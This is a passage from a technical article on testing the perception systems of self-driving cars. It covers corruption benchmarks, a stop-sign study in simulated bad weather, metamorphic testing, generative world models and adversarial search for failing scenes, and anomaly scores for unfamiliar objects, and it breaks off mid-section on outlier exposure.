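General models have since done much better on CODA. *Training-Free Open-Ended Object Detection and Segmentation via Attention as Prompts* (Lin, Wang and Tang, 2024) reached 40.1% without training on CODA. Its method asks a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, to list the objects in a scene. It then uses the VLM's internal attention values to locate each object, and a segmentation model outlines it. Given the true boxes, the segmentation model scored only 54.1%, so 40.1% is fairly close to the best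 this method could do. But the method combines results from ten question prompts, and from the whole image and its four quarters, so it is probably too slow for a moving car.

All such scores depend on complete labels. In *Beyond Known Objects*, Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026) re-annotated a test set of everyday photographs and raised the number of labelled unknown objects from 433 to 1,853, in slightly fewer images. Under the old labels, a detector that found one of the missing objects got no credit, and the find could be counted as a false detection. Zhang, Lu and Betz also examined why a standard detector misses unknown objects. Its confidence scores separated known objects from background well (a distance of 0.530 between the two distributions) but hardly separated unknown objects from background (0.126). Lowering the confidence threshold to detect more unknown objects would therefore also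 produce false detections from the background.

### Degrading good images

Degraded images are cheaper, because the labels of the originals still apply. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, set the usual pattern. They applied 15 corruptions, covering noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts such as heavy compression, at five severities each. If *P*(*c*, *s*) is the detector's score under corruption *c* at severity *s*, the mean performance under corruption is

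mPC = [sum of *P*(*c*, *s*) over all *c* and *s*] / (number of corruptions × number of severities)

and the relative performance is

rPC = mPC / *P*(clean)

For example, the detector Faster R-CNN had an average precision of 36.4 on clean street scenes from Cityscapes and a mean of 12.2, about a third as high, over the 75 degraded versions.

The mean conceals how the decline happens. Suppose a detector scores 40 on clean images and these values on degraded ones:

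| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 38 | 35 | 28 | 14 | 5 | 24 |
| Blur | 30 | 27 | 24 | 21 | 18 | 24 |

The relative performance is 60% in both rows. Performance declines steadily as blur becomes more severe, but drops sharply when fog exceeds severity 3. An engineer could use that drop to decide how much fog the operational design domain should allow. Relative performance can also make a weak detector look better than it is, since a detector whose score falls from 10 to 9 has a relative performance of 90% even though both scores are poor. Michaelis and colleagues therefore report the clean score, the corrupted score and the relative performance together.

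Testing a car with several sensors requires corrupting their data consistently. In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026), simulated fog alters the camera image, removes some lidar points depending on their distance, and weakens the rest. Snow adds false lidar points, while night changes only the camera image. To simulate sensor loss, the researchers blank out cameras, narrow the lidar's field of view, reduce its number of beams or remove its data altogether. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (2026) adds occlusion, using opaque masks near the centre of the camera image.

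Current detectors perform much better under some of these corruptions than others. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports 73.8% mAP for its camera-lidar detector under motion blur on nuScenes-C, a corrupted version of nuScenes. That is 6.6 points higher than RoboFusion, an earlier method. In snow, which degrades both sensors at once, the new detector scored 1.9 points lower than RoboFusion.

Simulated weather is only useful if it predicts performance in real weather. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, ran many segmentation models on synthetic corruptions and on real photographs taken in bad conditions. They then calculated how closely the two sets of scores agreed across models:

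| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| mean of all 15 | all conditions | 0.759 |
| snow | snow | 0.867 |
| frost | fog | 0.680 |
| fog | fog | 0.349 |
| brightness | night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy overall, and *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) goes further, arguing that they spare researchers the effort of photographing bad weather. The overall figure supports using synthetic corruptions to choose between models. But pasted-on frost predicted the models' ranking in real fog better than synthetic fog did, so the figure doesn't support using synthetic fog to decide whether a car may drive in fog. Even a perfect correlation would give only the order of the models, not how far each one's accuracy falls.

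### A stop sign in bad weather

Vassilev and colleagues, most of them at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested whether a car could still stop in time when its camera images were degraded. They ran five detectors (YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR) on images from CARLA, a driving simulator, in which a car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h). All five had learned stop signs from a large collection of photographs, so the object was familiar and only its appearance changed.

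The first set of tests combined three levels each of cloud, rain and fog with three heights of the sun, three directions of sunlight and four degrees of occlusion, giving 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. A second set of 1,056 scenarios used more extreme weather and added trees, graffiti and altered signs.

Passing required the five detectors' average confidence to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, the stopping distance used for a dry road, and to remain at or above 0.75 from then on. This rule is strict because if one detector reports nothing, the other four must average 0.94. Vassilev and colleagues measured sensitivity by the standard deviation of the five confidences, which grows as the detectors disagree more.

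| Scenario | Average confidence at the stopping distance | Course of the approach |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, clear day, parked ambulance hides part of the sign | about 0 | reaches 0.75 only within 13.55 m |
| Simulated, rainy night, same ambulance | about 0 | 0.68 at 16.55 m, 0.55 at 13.55 m, 0.75 at about 12.55 m |
| Simulated, clear day, sign with altered colours and texture | 0.40 | rises and falls until about 8 m |
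| Simulated, dense fog and low sun, altered sign | 0.02 | reaches 0.75 at 11 to 12 m |
| Real road, 10 mph, person in front of the sign | above 0.75 | above 0.75 from 28 m, drops to 0.15 at 10 m, recovers by 7 m |
| Real road, 25 mph, person in front of the sign | about 0 | reaches 0.75 at about 13 m |

At 30 mph the car covers the 12 metres between 25.55 and 13.55 in 0.9 seconds, so the delay in the first row takes away that much braking time. In the rows where confidence rises and then drops, a planner that had begun to brake might stop braking when the sign seemed to disappear.

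Disagreement between the detectors did not reveal every failure. In the drive at 25 mph, all five gave the sign a confidence near zero at the stopping distance, so the standard deviation was tiny even though every detector was wrong. A low standard deviation is reassuring only if the average confidence is high.

The study covers one kind of object, and its two real drives can only loosely confirm the simulations. CARLA's weather is simplified, and its cameras produce no motion blur. Vassilev and colleagues say only that "a significant portion" of the scenarios went well, so the examples show that these failures occur but not how often. Testing every combination also became impractical as they added conditions.

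### Tests without labels

Metamorphic testing avoids labelling by comparing a program's answers with each other. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, and then checks for that effect. As *DeepRoad* (2018) sets it out, if *f* is the change to the input *i* and *g* the expected change to the output, a correct program *p* satisfies

*p*(*f*(*i*)) = *g*(*p*(*i*))

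A program that calculates sines should give sin(−*x*) = −sin(*x*), which a tester can check without knowing the sine of any particular number. In perception tests, the output should often stay the same when the input changes. If a detector reports three cars and a pedestrian in a picture, but only the three cars after software brightens it slightly, at least one answer is wrong. The comparison doesn't show which one, because the pedestrian may have been a false detection.

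*Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019) pasted an extra object into a picture and required all the other detections to stay the same. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) also deletes objects, and requires the detector to find an inserted object and stop reporting a deleted one. Requiring exact equality is too strict because boxes shift slightly whenever the image changes, and each shift would count as an error, but a loose rule misses real errors. *DeepTest* (2017), which tested networks that output a steering angle, allowed the angle to vary in line with the network's error on the original images, multiplied by an adjustable factor.

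Sometimes the assumed relation is wrong. Light fog should not change the list of detected objects, but sufficiently dense fog leaves no trace of a pedestrian in the image. A detector that still reported the pedestrian just as confidently would be responding to something else in the image. A better relation for fog is that confidence should not rise as the fog thickens, and that the detection should last as long as a person can still see the pedestrian. Someone then has to judge when the pedestrian stops being visible, which brings back some of the labelling work. Inserting an object creates a similar problem if it hides one already in the image.

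Relations about driving need the same care. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) includes one in which the output should change, with the car slowing down when day becomes night. Under another, a car avoiding an obstacle should steer the same way after the tester adds more road users. This is reasonable if they are on the far pavement, but not if one is standing where the car was going to swerve.

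*MarMot* (2023) points out that a detector can also satisfy every metamorphic relation and still be wrong. If it misses a wheelchair in both the original picture and the brightened one, its outputs agree. Metamorphic tests are therefore good at finding unstable detections, but they reveal a consistently missed object only if the tester inserted it.

### From single errors to groups

All these tests produce long lists of failed images, and engineers need to know what the images have in common. One way is to record attributes for every test object, such as its class, distance, lighting and how much of it is hidden, and then compare error rates. Suppose a detector misses 200 of 2,000 cyclists:

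| Cyclists | Number | Missed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 2,000 | 200 | 10% |
| at dusk | 300 | 45 | 15% |
| partly behind vans | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| at dusk and partly behind vans | 40 | 24 | 60% |

Neither dusk nor vans alone would cause much alarm, but the detector missed 24 of the 40 cyclists who were partly behind vans at dusk. Having identified this group, engineers can collect more examples, estimate how often the cars will meet the situation, restrict driving at dusk until they have a remedy, and test the remedy on new images from the same group. If they had only the 24 images, they could train the detector on those until it passed, but they would not know whether it could find other cyclists in the same conditions.

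The group needs confirmation on new images before anyone relies on it, because ten attributes with three values each give 405 pairs of values, and among so many small groups a few will have high error rates by chance. The method also finds only causes that somebody recorded. If the problem were the colour of the vans and nobody had recorded colours, the table would not show it.

In a simulator, the attributes don't need to be labelled, because the tester set them. Vassilev and colleagues drew a map for each of the ten possible pairs of their five weather settings. YOLOv8's results were least stable where dense fog coincided with a sun below the horizon.

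Testers can also group errors by what is wrong with the output. In *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving*, Manalu, Hoang and colleagues (2026) gave 25 video models 1,709 dashcam clips of unusual events in 88 categories. GPT-5, which OpenAI has since superseded, scored highest, at 46.5%. The models repeatedly gave fluent descriptions that left out the hazard, which correspond to missed detections. They also repeatedly described vehicles or actions that were not there, which corresponds to false detections.

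### When a test set stops being new

A published test set loses its novelty once developers train on it, and this has happened to CODA. *AppleVLM* (2026) fine-tunes its driving model on CODA-LM, a set of 9,768 corner-case images with questions and answers. *Towards Safe Mobility* (2026) attributes a rival's better result on CODA-LM partly to training on CODA data that the rival's developers had expanded from 37,000 to 184,000 items. Training on rare objects is sensible and probably makes the models better, but the score then measures how well a model has learned CODA's kinds of object. Keeping separate images for the test does not help much, because the training and test images contain the same kinds of object, such as cones, barriers and dogs.

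Outside testers may be unable to tell which objects are new to a general model. They can check an object against the list of labels in a conventional detector's training data, but a model trained on a vast collection of web images and text has no such list. *CODE* (2026) warns that such models may have been trained on common benchmark categories, so it relies mainly on test images from specialised fields such as surgery and underwater photography. The same doubt applies to the 40.1% that Lin and colleagues reached on CODA. Their method used no CODA images for training, but the models it uses had very likely been trained on images of traffic cones.

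Testing with known corruptions has a similar weakness, because a detector trained on them could score well and still fail in weather that nobody had simulated. Michaelis and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on one kind of distortion did not help with other kinds. They ask developers not to train on the 15 test corruptions, and provide four others for use during development.

Corruptions are an even poorer substitute for unknown objects. Watanabe and Wolf (2018), in *Verisimilar Percept Sequences Tests for Autonomous Driving Intelligent Agent Assessment*, listed corrupted data and objects absent from training as separate problems. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) uses a different detection method for each. A corruption test changes the pixels and keeps the labels, so it only measures performance on labelled objects. A detector could keep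 its full accuracy across all 75 combinations of corruption and severity and still miss an unlabelled object, such as a mattress.

A company can keep its own test images private and replace them regularly. CODA's search procedure suits this because it needs only a working detector and unlabelled camera and lidar recordings. Each month of driving supplies more recordings to search. But the procedure finds only what the cars have already driven past. To test on anything else, engineers have to create the images, for instance with generative models.

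## Generating images and scenes that have never occurred

Generative models learn from existing images how to produce new ones. Amos-Binks, Dannenhauer and Gilpin (2023), in *Anticipatory Thinking Challenges in Open Worlds*, proposed using them to test self-driving cars on situations that nobody has recorded. They point out that developers test cars in simulations with a fixed set of contents, but unknown risks far outnumber known ones on the road. They use "anticipatory thinking" to mean spotting a risk and reducing it in advance, as people do when they take an umbrella. They set two challenges for perception systems, called Object Bias and Rare Scenes.

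### Two loops for making test cases

The Object Bias challenge starts from errors made on the road:

1. Engineers collect objects that the perception system mislabelled while driving, such as a stop sign with faded paint.
2. A generative model produces many similar objects, for instance signs that have faded in other ways or have odd shadows across them.
3. Engineers run the perception system on these objects during development and record its errors.
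4. They change the system, release it, and feed the next mislabelled objects back into step 1.

Rare Scenes assumes that the detector is mostly right about single objects, and looks for trouble in how they are arranged:

1. Engineers start from a strange scene that really occurred, such as the truck carrying traffic lights.
2. A generative model takes objects that are common in the training data and changes their orientation or surroundings. It might lay a road sign on the ground, or combine objects that rarely appear together.
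3. Engineers run the whole driving system on the new scene, since every label may be correct. They check whether the system recognises that something is unusual and avoids a dangerous reaction, such as stopping on a motorway.
4. They vary the scene and repeat the test.

The object loop starts only after a car makes an error, and it covers only similar cases. An error on a faded stop sign, for example, leads to other damaged signs but never to a chain across a driveway. The scene loop doesn't need an earlier error, but someone still has to think of the scene.

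Amos-Binks and colleagues proposed both loops but tested neither. They suggested combining two older kinds of image generator, variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks, with knowledge of the physical world so that the scenes remain possible. They hoped that whole families of variations would be harder to game than a fixed benchmark. In their slides, *Perception Challenge*, Gilpin, Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer add that developers lack data on failures and can't ethically collect it by driving cars into danger. They compare the errors observed so far, the errors that generated content could reveal, and all errors, but don't estimate the size of any of these sets.

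### How the generators work

Most current image generators are diffusion models. During training, a program mixes real images with random noise, and a network learns to undo the mixing. Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *M4World*, use this mixture to train a generator of driving scenes:

*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*ε* + *t x*₀

Here *x*₀ is the real image, *ε* is the noise, and *t* runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean image). The network learns to predict *x*₀ − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the image. For example, if a pixel has a brightness of 0.8 and a noise value of −0.2, then at *t* = 0.5 the mixture is 0.3 and the direction is 1.0. Following that direction for the remaining half gives 0.3 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.8, the original brightness. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and follows the network's predicted direction in small steps. It usually works on a compressed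 version of the image to save computing time. Because the network was trained on images with descriptions, a new description guides it towards a matching image.

A driving world model extends this to video. It generates the next frames from the earlier ones and a set of controls:

next frames ~ *p*(next frames | frames so far, controls)

M4World generates matching views for up to ten cameras, together with lidar scans, which it treats as images whose pixels hold distances. A tester can control such a model in several ways:

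| Control | What the tester supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scene text | weather and time of day | a rainy night |
| Layout | a road map, and a 3D box and class for each object | a cyclist 20 metres ahead |
| Object appearance | a description or picture of one object | a truck covered in branches |
| Trajectory | the car's own path | the same junction approached from another lane |
| Reference image | a real or edited first frame | a cement mixer in place of the bus ahead |

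In a closed-loop test, the driving software's steering and braking determine the car's trajectory, so if the software detects an obstacle late, the obstacle is closer in the next frame. *HelloWorld* (2026), which describes another driving world model, warns that generating frames in response to actions is not enough for a validated closed loop, which also requires correct vehicle dynamics, traffic that reacts to the car, and measurements taken with the driving software running.

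### What generation adds to simulators and reconstructions

Testers could already create scenes in two ways. A graphics simulator such as CARLA gives exact control and exact labels, but its images look different from real camera images. Reconstruction software builds a three-dimensional model of a recorded street, often out of many small coloured blobs called Gaussians, and renders it from new viewpoints. The result looks real near the recorded route, but Waymo (2026) reports that it breaks down visually when the simulated route departs too far from the recorded one, because the cameras never captured those views.

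A generator can fill in what the cameras missed and add objects that were never there, but its geometry is less reliable than a reconstruction's. *Xiaomi Auto World Model* (2026) rates the geometric consistency of reconstruction as strong and that of pure generation as weak, and notes that generated videos drift as they get longer. Xiaomi's system uses a reconstruction to set the geometry and a generator to fill in the unseen regions.

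*CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) shows that reconstruction can produce new collision scenarios without inventing objects. In each of 53 recorded nuScenes scenes, a vehicle already present was moved onto a collision course with the test car. Where possible, the software selected vehicles that the original cameras had seen from the required angles, and a second program repaired damaged parts of the rendered images. Of 1,060 attempts, 979 gave the threatening vehicle a physically feasible path. At distances of 5 to 35 metres, a detector found the moved vehicles in more than 95% of unobstructed views.

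That figure is reassuring for the study's purpose of training and testing planners. Theocharous and colleagues used detection to check the quality of the rendered vehicles, but in a perception test the same filter could remove the images on which a detector fails. The method also rearranges ordinary vehicles, so it can produce a car coming from an unexpected direction but not a kind of object absent from the recordings.

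### A truck hidden by trees

The clearest result for a rare object comes from Cheng and colleagues, who chose trucks hauling large trees. The branches hide almost the whole truck from behind. Fewer than five clips of such trucks had turned up in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving.

Even their generator could not be relied on to draw objects this rare, so they first adapted it. They trained a small add-on while leaving the original network unchanged, taking half the training clips from the rare case and half from ordinary driving. The adapted model then produced 500 ten-second clips of tree-hauling trucks in varied scenes. Cheng and colleagues trained one detector on 50,000 real clips and another on the same clips plus the 500 synthetic ones:

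| Training clips | Recall on tree-hauling trucks | mAP on the regular test set |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 real | 1.0% | 66.7% |
| 50,000 real and 500 synthetic | 69.7% | 66.8% |

The test set contained 99 labelled boxes around such trucks, of which the first detector found one and the second found 69. The second detector performed no worse on ordinary traffic. The generated trucks must have resembled real ones in ways that affect detection, because training on them helped so much.

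It is less clear how far this generalises, because the paper doesn't report whether the 99 boxes come from different clips than those used to adapt the generator. With so few recorded clips, the boxes may show only a few trucks, and the second detector may have learned to recognise those particular trucks. The comparison also lacks a detector trained on the few real clips repeated many times, which would show how much of the gain came from generation.

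The experiment adds training data to address a weakness the developers already knew about. The 1.0% came from testing on real images. To find errors with generated scenes, testers have to run an existing detector on them and look for the ones it gets wrong.

### Searching for scenes that fail

Generating scenes at random wastes most of the effort, because a good detector handles most of them. A search uses the detector's output on one scene to choose the next. Let *θ* be the variables that define a scene, such as the height of the sun, the density of the fog and the position of a pedestrian. The generator *G* turns them into an image, the detector *f* processes it, and *y*(*θ*) is the correct answer. The search looks for the *θ* that maximises

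*L*(*f*(*G*(*θ*)), *y*(*θ*)) − *λR*(*G*(*θ*)), with *θ* in Θ

The loss *L* rises as the detector's answer gets worse. *R* measures how unrealistic the image is, *λ* sets how much that counts, and Θ is the range of allowed scenes, which testers can match to the operational design domain. Suppose *L* is 1 minus the detector's confidence in a pedestrian, and *λ* is 1:

| Generated scene | Confidence | *L* | *R* | Score |
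|---|---|---|---|---|
| pedestrian at noon | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| pedestrian at dusk in rain | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| pedestrian in a grey coat against a grey wall at dusk | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| pedestrian without legs, half merged into the wall | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

The search picks the grey coat. Without the realism term, it would pick the pedestrian without legs, which has little relevance to real streets. The result depends on whether *R* separates unrealistic images from realistic ones, and no formula for realism does so reliably.

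If the generator and the detector are both neural networks, the program can calculate how a small change to each variable would affect the score, then adjust the variables to raise it. Otherwise, it can use an evolutionary search, which scores a population of scenes, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and combines or slightly alters them to make the next population.

Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, used the gradient approach to find errors in the detector YOLOv8. Their method, HyNeA, generates a street scene from noise and confirms that the detector finds the intended class in it. It then adjusts a helper network attached to the generator, so that the scene changes gradually, and stops once the detector's answer is wrong. It minimises

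‖*A* − *B*‖ + (1/*D*) × [sum of CE(*ŷ*, *t*) over the *D* detections]

*A* is the original image, *B* is the altered one, and the first term is the square root of the sum of their squared pixel differences. In the second term, *ŷ* is the detector's class scores for one detection, *t* is a wrong answer chosen in advance, and CE is the cross-entropy, which falls as the scores approach *t*. The program uses the five most confident detections. Minimising this sum serves the same purpose as maximising the earlier score, with closeness to the original image used as a proxy for realism.

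Weissl and colleagues made 50 driving test images with HyNeA and 50 with GIFTbench, an evolutionary method that uses the same image generator:

| | HyNeA | GIFTbench |
|---|---|---|
| Detections whose class changed | 100% | 72% |
| Detector runs per test image | 5.7 | 232 |
| Time per test image | 113 s | 175 s |

The 100% is the success rate of a search that keeps altering an image until the detector errs, so it does not measure how often YOLOv8 would err on the road. The saving in time is also much smaller than the saving in detector runs, because calculating gradients through a diffusion model is slow.

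Searching over video takes more computation. M4World generates 2.3 frames per second for six cameras and a lidar at medium resolution, running on eight high-end graphics processors. A ten-second scene at ten frames per second therefore takes about 43 seconds to generate, and an evolutionary search that needed 232 attempts would take almost three hours for one scene.

A search that may alter the whole image can also alter the object it is testing. If it erases a car until the detector no longer reports one, the detector is right. Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025), in *AUTHENTICATION*, prevented this by keeping the object's pixels and regenerating everything around it. A segmentation model cut out the car, and a diffusion model drew a new background from a prompt such as an autumn scene with fog. At each step, the program changed the noise *ε* in the direction that increased the detection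 loss:

*ε*(new) = *ε* + *α* × (∂*L*/∂*z*ₜ) × (∂*z*ₜ/∂*ε*)

Here *z*ₜ is the partly finished image in compressed form, and *α* is the step size. Of the generated images, 6.58% caused a missed detection, a wrong class or a false detection. The protected object probably explains part of the difference from HyNeA's 100%, although the detectors and stopping rules also differed. Zarei and colleagues give no rate for backgrounds generated without the search, so it isn't clear how much the search contributed.

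The detectors' errors on generated images suggested causes that engineers could check. Low-contrast scenes with fog or rain often led to missed detections. In one common error, a detector reported a car as a truck when part of the road was visible behind the car's roof. Checking whether this error recurs in real photographs with the same alignment is a better use of the generated image than counting it as a failure.

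### What Waymo, Wayve and NVIDIA use

Waymo announced its own world model in February 2026. It is built on Genie 3, a general Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the car's driving, the scene's layout or a text prompt, and can turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur and a truck facing the wrong way. Waymo argues that a model trained only on the company's own recordings could not produce events its fleet has never encountered.

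The announcement calls the simulations highly realistic but gives no figures comparing a detector's results on generated and real scenes. One example is a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Two months later, a Waymo car detected water on a real road and still drove into it. Engineers may have been able to generate a flood without having tested the car's response to one or decided what response would count as a pass.

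Wayve, a British company, released GAIA-3 in December 2025. Its predecessor, described in *GAIA-2* (2025), generated matching multi-camera videos of streets in Britain, the United States and Germany. EVMagz reports that GAIA-3 has 15 billion parameters, about twice as many as GAIA-2, and was trained on about ten times as much data. Wayve presents it as a tool for evaluation. It can produce dangerous variants of a scene and show the same scene through another vehicle's cameras. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the company says early studies found that simulated tests closely match real driving results, and that the rejection rate for synthetic tests fell fivefold. A tester would want to know the actual rates, because a fivefold fall could be from 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%.

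NVIDIA presented OmniDreams in 2026 as a real-time world model for closed-loop simulation of autonomous vehicles. Other developers also build on NVIDIA's models, and the main version of HelloWorld starts from Cosmos-Predict2.5. Neither example shows how accurately these generators predict a detector's errors on the road.

Outsiders have no agreed way to check such claims. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a review for policymakers from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, finds that no current benchmark is adequate for judging whether a world model is fit for safety-critical use.

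### Whether the detector or the picture is wrong

When a detector misses a generated cyclist, the generator may have drawn the cyclist badly. *ZYT-World* (2026), which describes a real-time driving simulator, reports glowing highlights, blurred texture and malformed small objects in long videos made with its basic training method. Adding a training term that compares generated frames with real ones reduced the glow around tail lights and better preserved the outlines of small objects. Defects in small objects are a particular problem because detectors already have the least information about distant pedestrians and cyclists.

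The generator is also limited by its training data. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that generators produce flawed images of rare conditions, probably because they have learned from few realistic examples, and that they can fail to follow a text prompt about the details of an object. A generator and a detector trained on the same company's recordings may therefore have the same gaps, so the generator may be worst at producing the scenes the detector most needs to be tested on. Training the generator on general video reduces this overlap but doesn't remove it, because people film some things far more than others.

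The label can be wrong even if the picture looks good. If a tester specifies a box for a cyclist and the generator leaves the cyclist out, the test wrongly records that the detector missed a cyclist. Labeling the finished images with another detector can instead leave objects unlabeled. Zeng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *One Image is All You Need*, generate new scenes from a single reference photograph and label them with Grounding DINO, a general detector, keeping detections above a confidence of 0.3. This is a reasonable way to make training data in bulk, but in a test, any object that Grounding DINO missed would have no label, so the detector under test would not lose points for missing it too.

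People can check labels, although they don't always agree. Weissl and colleagues showed 20 raters, in two groups, generated images of things like pizzas and sharks. The raters judged that 78.7% of HyNeA's images still showed the original object, compared with 46.3% for GIFTbench. Agreement between raters was only fair. The study didn't include the driving images. If a similar share of HyNeA's driving images had lost the original object, about ten of the 50 apparent errors would not be errors.

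Developers often measure realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of image features in a generated set and a real one. Weissl and colleagues found that FID correlated closely with human ratings of HyNeA's images of subjects such as pizzas and sharks, with a rank correlation of 0.82. FID is questionable for rare scenes, because a realistic image of an elephant on a motorway would move the generated set away from ordinary traffic and make the score worse. Zeng and Dong (2026), in *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, also caution that better-looking output doesn't necessarily lead to safer driving in closed-loop tests.

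A more direct check uses pairs. Testers take a labelled recording, have the generator recreate it from the same layout and trajectory, and run one detector on both versions. Suppose the recordings contain 1,000 pedestrians:

| | Found in generated version | Missed in generated version |
|---|---|---|
| Found in real version | 860 | 60 |
| Missed in real version | 30 | 50 |

The detector misses 8% of the pedestrians in the real images and 11% in the generated ones. These similar averages hide two problems. Of the 110 misses in the generated images, 60 don't occur in the real ones, so the generator causes more than half of the errors an engineer would investigate. The generated images also fail to reproduce 30 of the 80 real misses.

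Cheng and colleagues come near to such a check by scoring real test videos alongside generated ones. A VLM answered yes-or-no questions about cropped images of objects:

| Question | Yes, real videos | Yes, M4World |
|---|---|---|
| Is this an object of the stated class? | 95.4% | 90.6% |
| Is it clearly discernible? | 74.6% | 67.2% |
| Does it match its text description? | 75.4% | 59.1% |
| Do the camera views show the same object? | 93.3% | 84.5% |

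The VLM rejected 4.6% of the real objects on the first question, so some of its answers are probably mistakes. Its rejection rate was 4.8 percentage points higher for the generated videos, which suggests that the generator made about one object in twenty missing or unrecognisable. That would roughly double the apparent number of errors for a detector that misses 5% of real objects. The effect could be larger for distant objects, because Cheng and colleagues scored only crops whose shorter side was more than 100 pixels.

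Engineers can check a generated scene against a real recording only if somebody has recorded that scene, and a generator that reproduces ordinary streets faithfully may still draw an elephant badly. The tree-hauling trucks offer limited evidence that generated objects can be realistic enough to train a detector, because the detector trained on generated trucks later found real ones. For a new object, engineers can first regenerate the scene several times with different noise, and again with an ordinary car in the object's place. If the detector misses the object every time but always finds the car, a drawing fault is less likely, though a generator can also draw the same object wrongly every time. Engineers can then build the scene on a closed course, with a real mattress or truck full of branches, and drive the car's own sensors past it.

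## Scoring how unfamiliar an image is

Recordings and image generators supply far more test images than engineers can look at. Engineers can choose which to inspect using an anomaly score, a number computed for an image, a region or a single pixel that should be higher for inputs less like the training data. Computing the score requires no labels, so engineers can run it on millions of frames before deployment and inspect those with the highest scores. A runtime monitor can use the same score on the road.

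### Four scores for three pixels

Suppose a segmentation network has only two classes, road and car, and there is a mattress in the lane. The network converts each pixel into features, the internal numbers it uses to tell its classes apart. From these it computes a logit for each class, which is higher the better that class fits. Real networks use hundreds of features, but two are enough for an example:

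| | Middle of a car | Edge between car and road | Mattress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | (7, 0) | (3, 0) | (4, 3) |
| Logits (road, car) | (1, 6) | (5, 5) | (2, 1) |

The simplest score uses the maximum softmax probability. Softmax turns the logits *f* into probabilities that add up to 1, and the score is the amount by which the largest of them falls short of 1:

*p*ₖ = exp(*f*ₖ) / [sum of exp(*f*ⱼ) over all classes *j*], score = 1 − max *p*ₖ

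The pixel in the middle of the car has a probability of 0.99 for "car", so it scores 0.01. The mattress has 0.73 for "road" and scores 0.27. The edge pixel is not unusual, but it scores 0.50, higher than the mattress, because softmax only compares the known classes with each other and two of them are tied at the edge.

The energy score keeps the size of the logits, which softmax discards:

energy = −log [sum of exp(*f*ⱼ) over all classes *j*]

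The energy is low if at least one class fits well. It is −6.01 for the car, −5.69 for the edge and −2.31 for the mattress, which now ranks highest because neither of its logits is large.

The Mahalanobis distance works on the features. For each class *c*, engineers calculate the mean *μ* of the training features, and they calculate a covariance matrix Σ that describes how the features vary around the means. A pixel with features *z* then scores

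min over *c* of (*z* − *μ*ᶜ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*ᶜ)

Suppose the mean is (0, 0) for road and (6, 0) for car, with a variance of 4 in the first feature and 1 in the second. The mattress is then (4 − 6)²/4 + 3²/1 = 10 from the cars and 13 from the road, so its score is 10, the smaller of the two. The edge scores 2.25 and the middle of the car 0.25. A deviation counts for more in a direction where the training features vary little.

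Mask-based scores need a network such as Mask2Former, which proposes perhaps a hundred masks for an image. Each mask *q* has a value *m* between 0 and 1 for every pixel and a confidence *c* in its most likely class. One version of the score, which Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, take from an earlier method called Maskomaly, is

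score(*x*) = 1 − max over *q* of [*m*(*q*, *x*) × *c*(*q*)]

A pixel scores highly if no mask with a confident known class covers it. The score is one minus the largest product of a mask's class confidence and the pixel's value in that mask. Suppose the road mask has a confidence of 0.98 and the car mask 0.96. If the mattress pixel has a value of 0.10 in the road mask and 0.05 in the car mask, its largest product is 0.10 × 0.98 = 0.098, so it scores 0.90. A pixel in the middle of the car, with a value of 0.98 in the car mask, scores 0.06. A pixel at the car's edge, with values of 0.85 in the car mask and 0.30 in the road mask, scores 0.18.

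| Score | Middle of a car | Edge | Mattress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − maximum softmax | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Energy | −6.01 | −5.69 | −2.31 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.25 | 2.25 | 10.00 |
| Mask-based | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

The scales differ, so only the order within a row matters. Engineers have to choose a threshold for each score separately.

The last three scores do well in this example because the network happens to give the mattress unusual features. If its features were (6, 0), the average for cars, the Mahalanobis score would be 0. The network computes the logits from the features, so they would resemble a car's, and the softmax and energy scores would also be low.

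### Training with outliers and with text

Developers can also train the network to be unsure about unfamiliar things. In outlier exposure, they add images of objects from outside the known classes and train on

loss = [mean of CE(*f*(*x*), *y*) over normal data] + *α* × [mean of CE(*f*(*x*′), *u*) over outliers]

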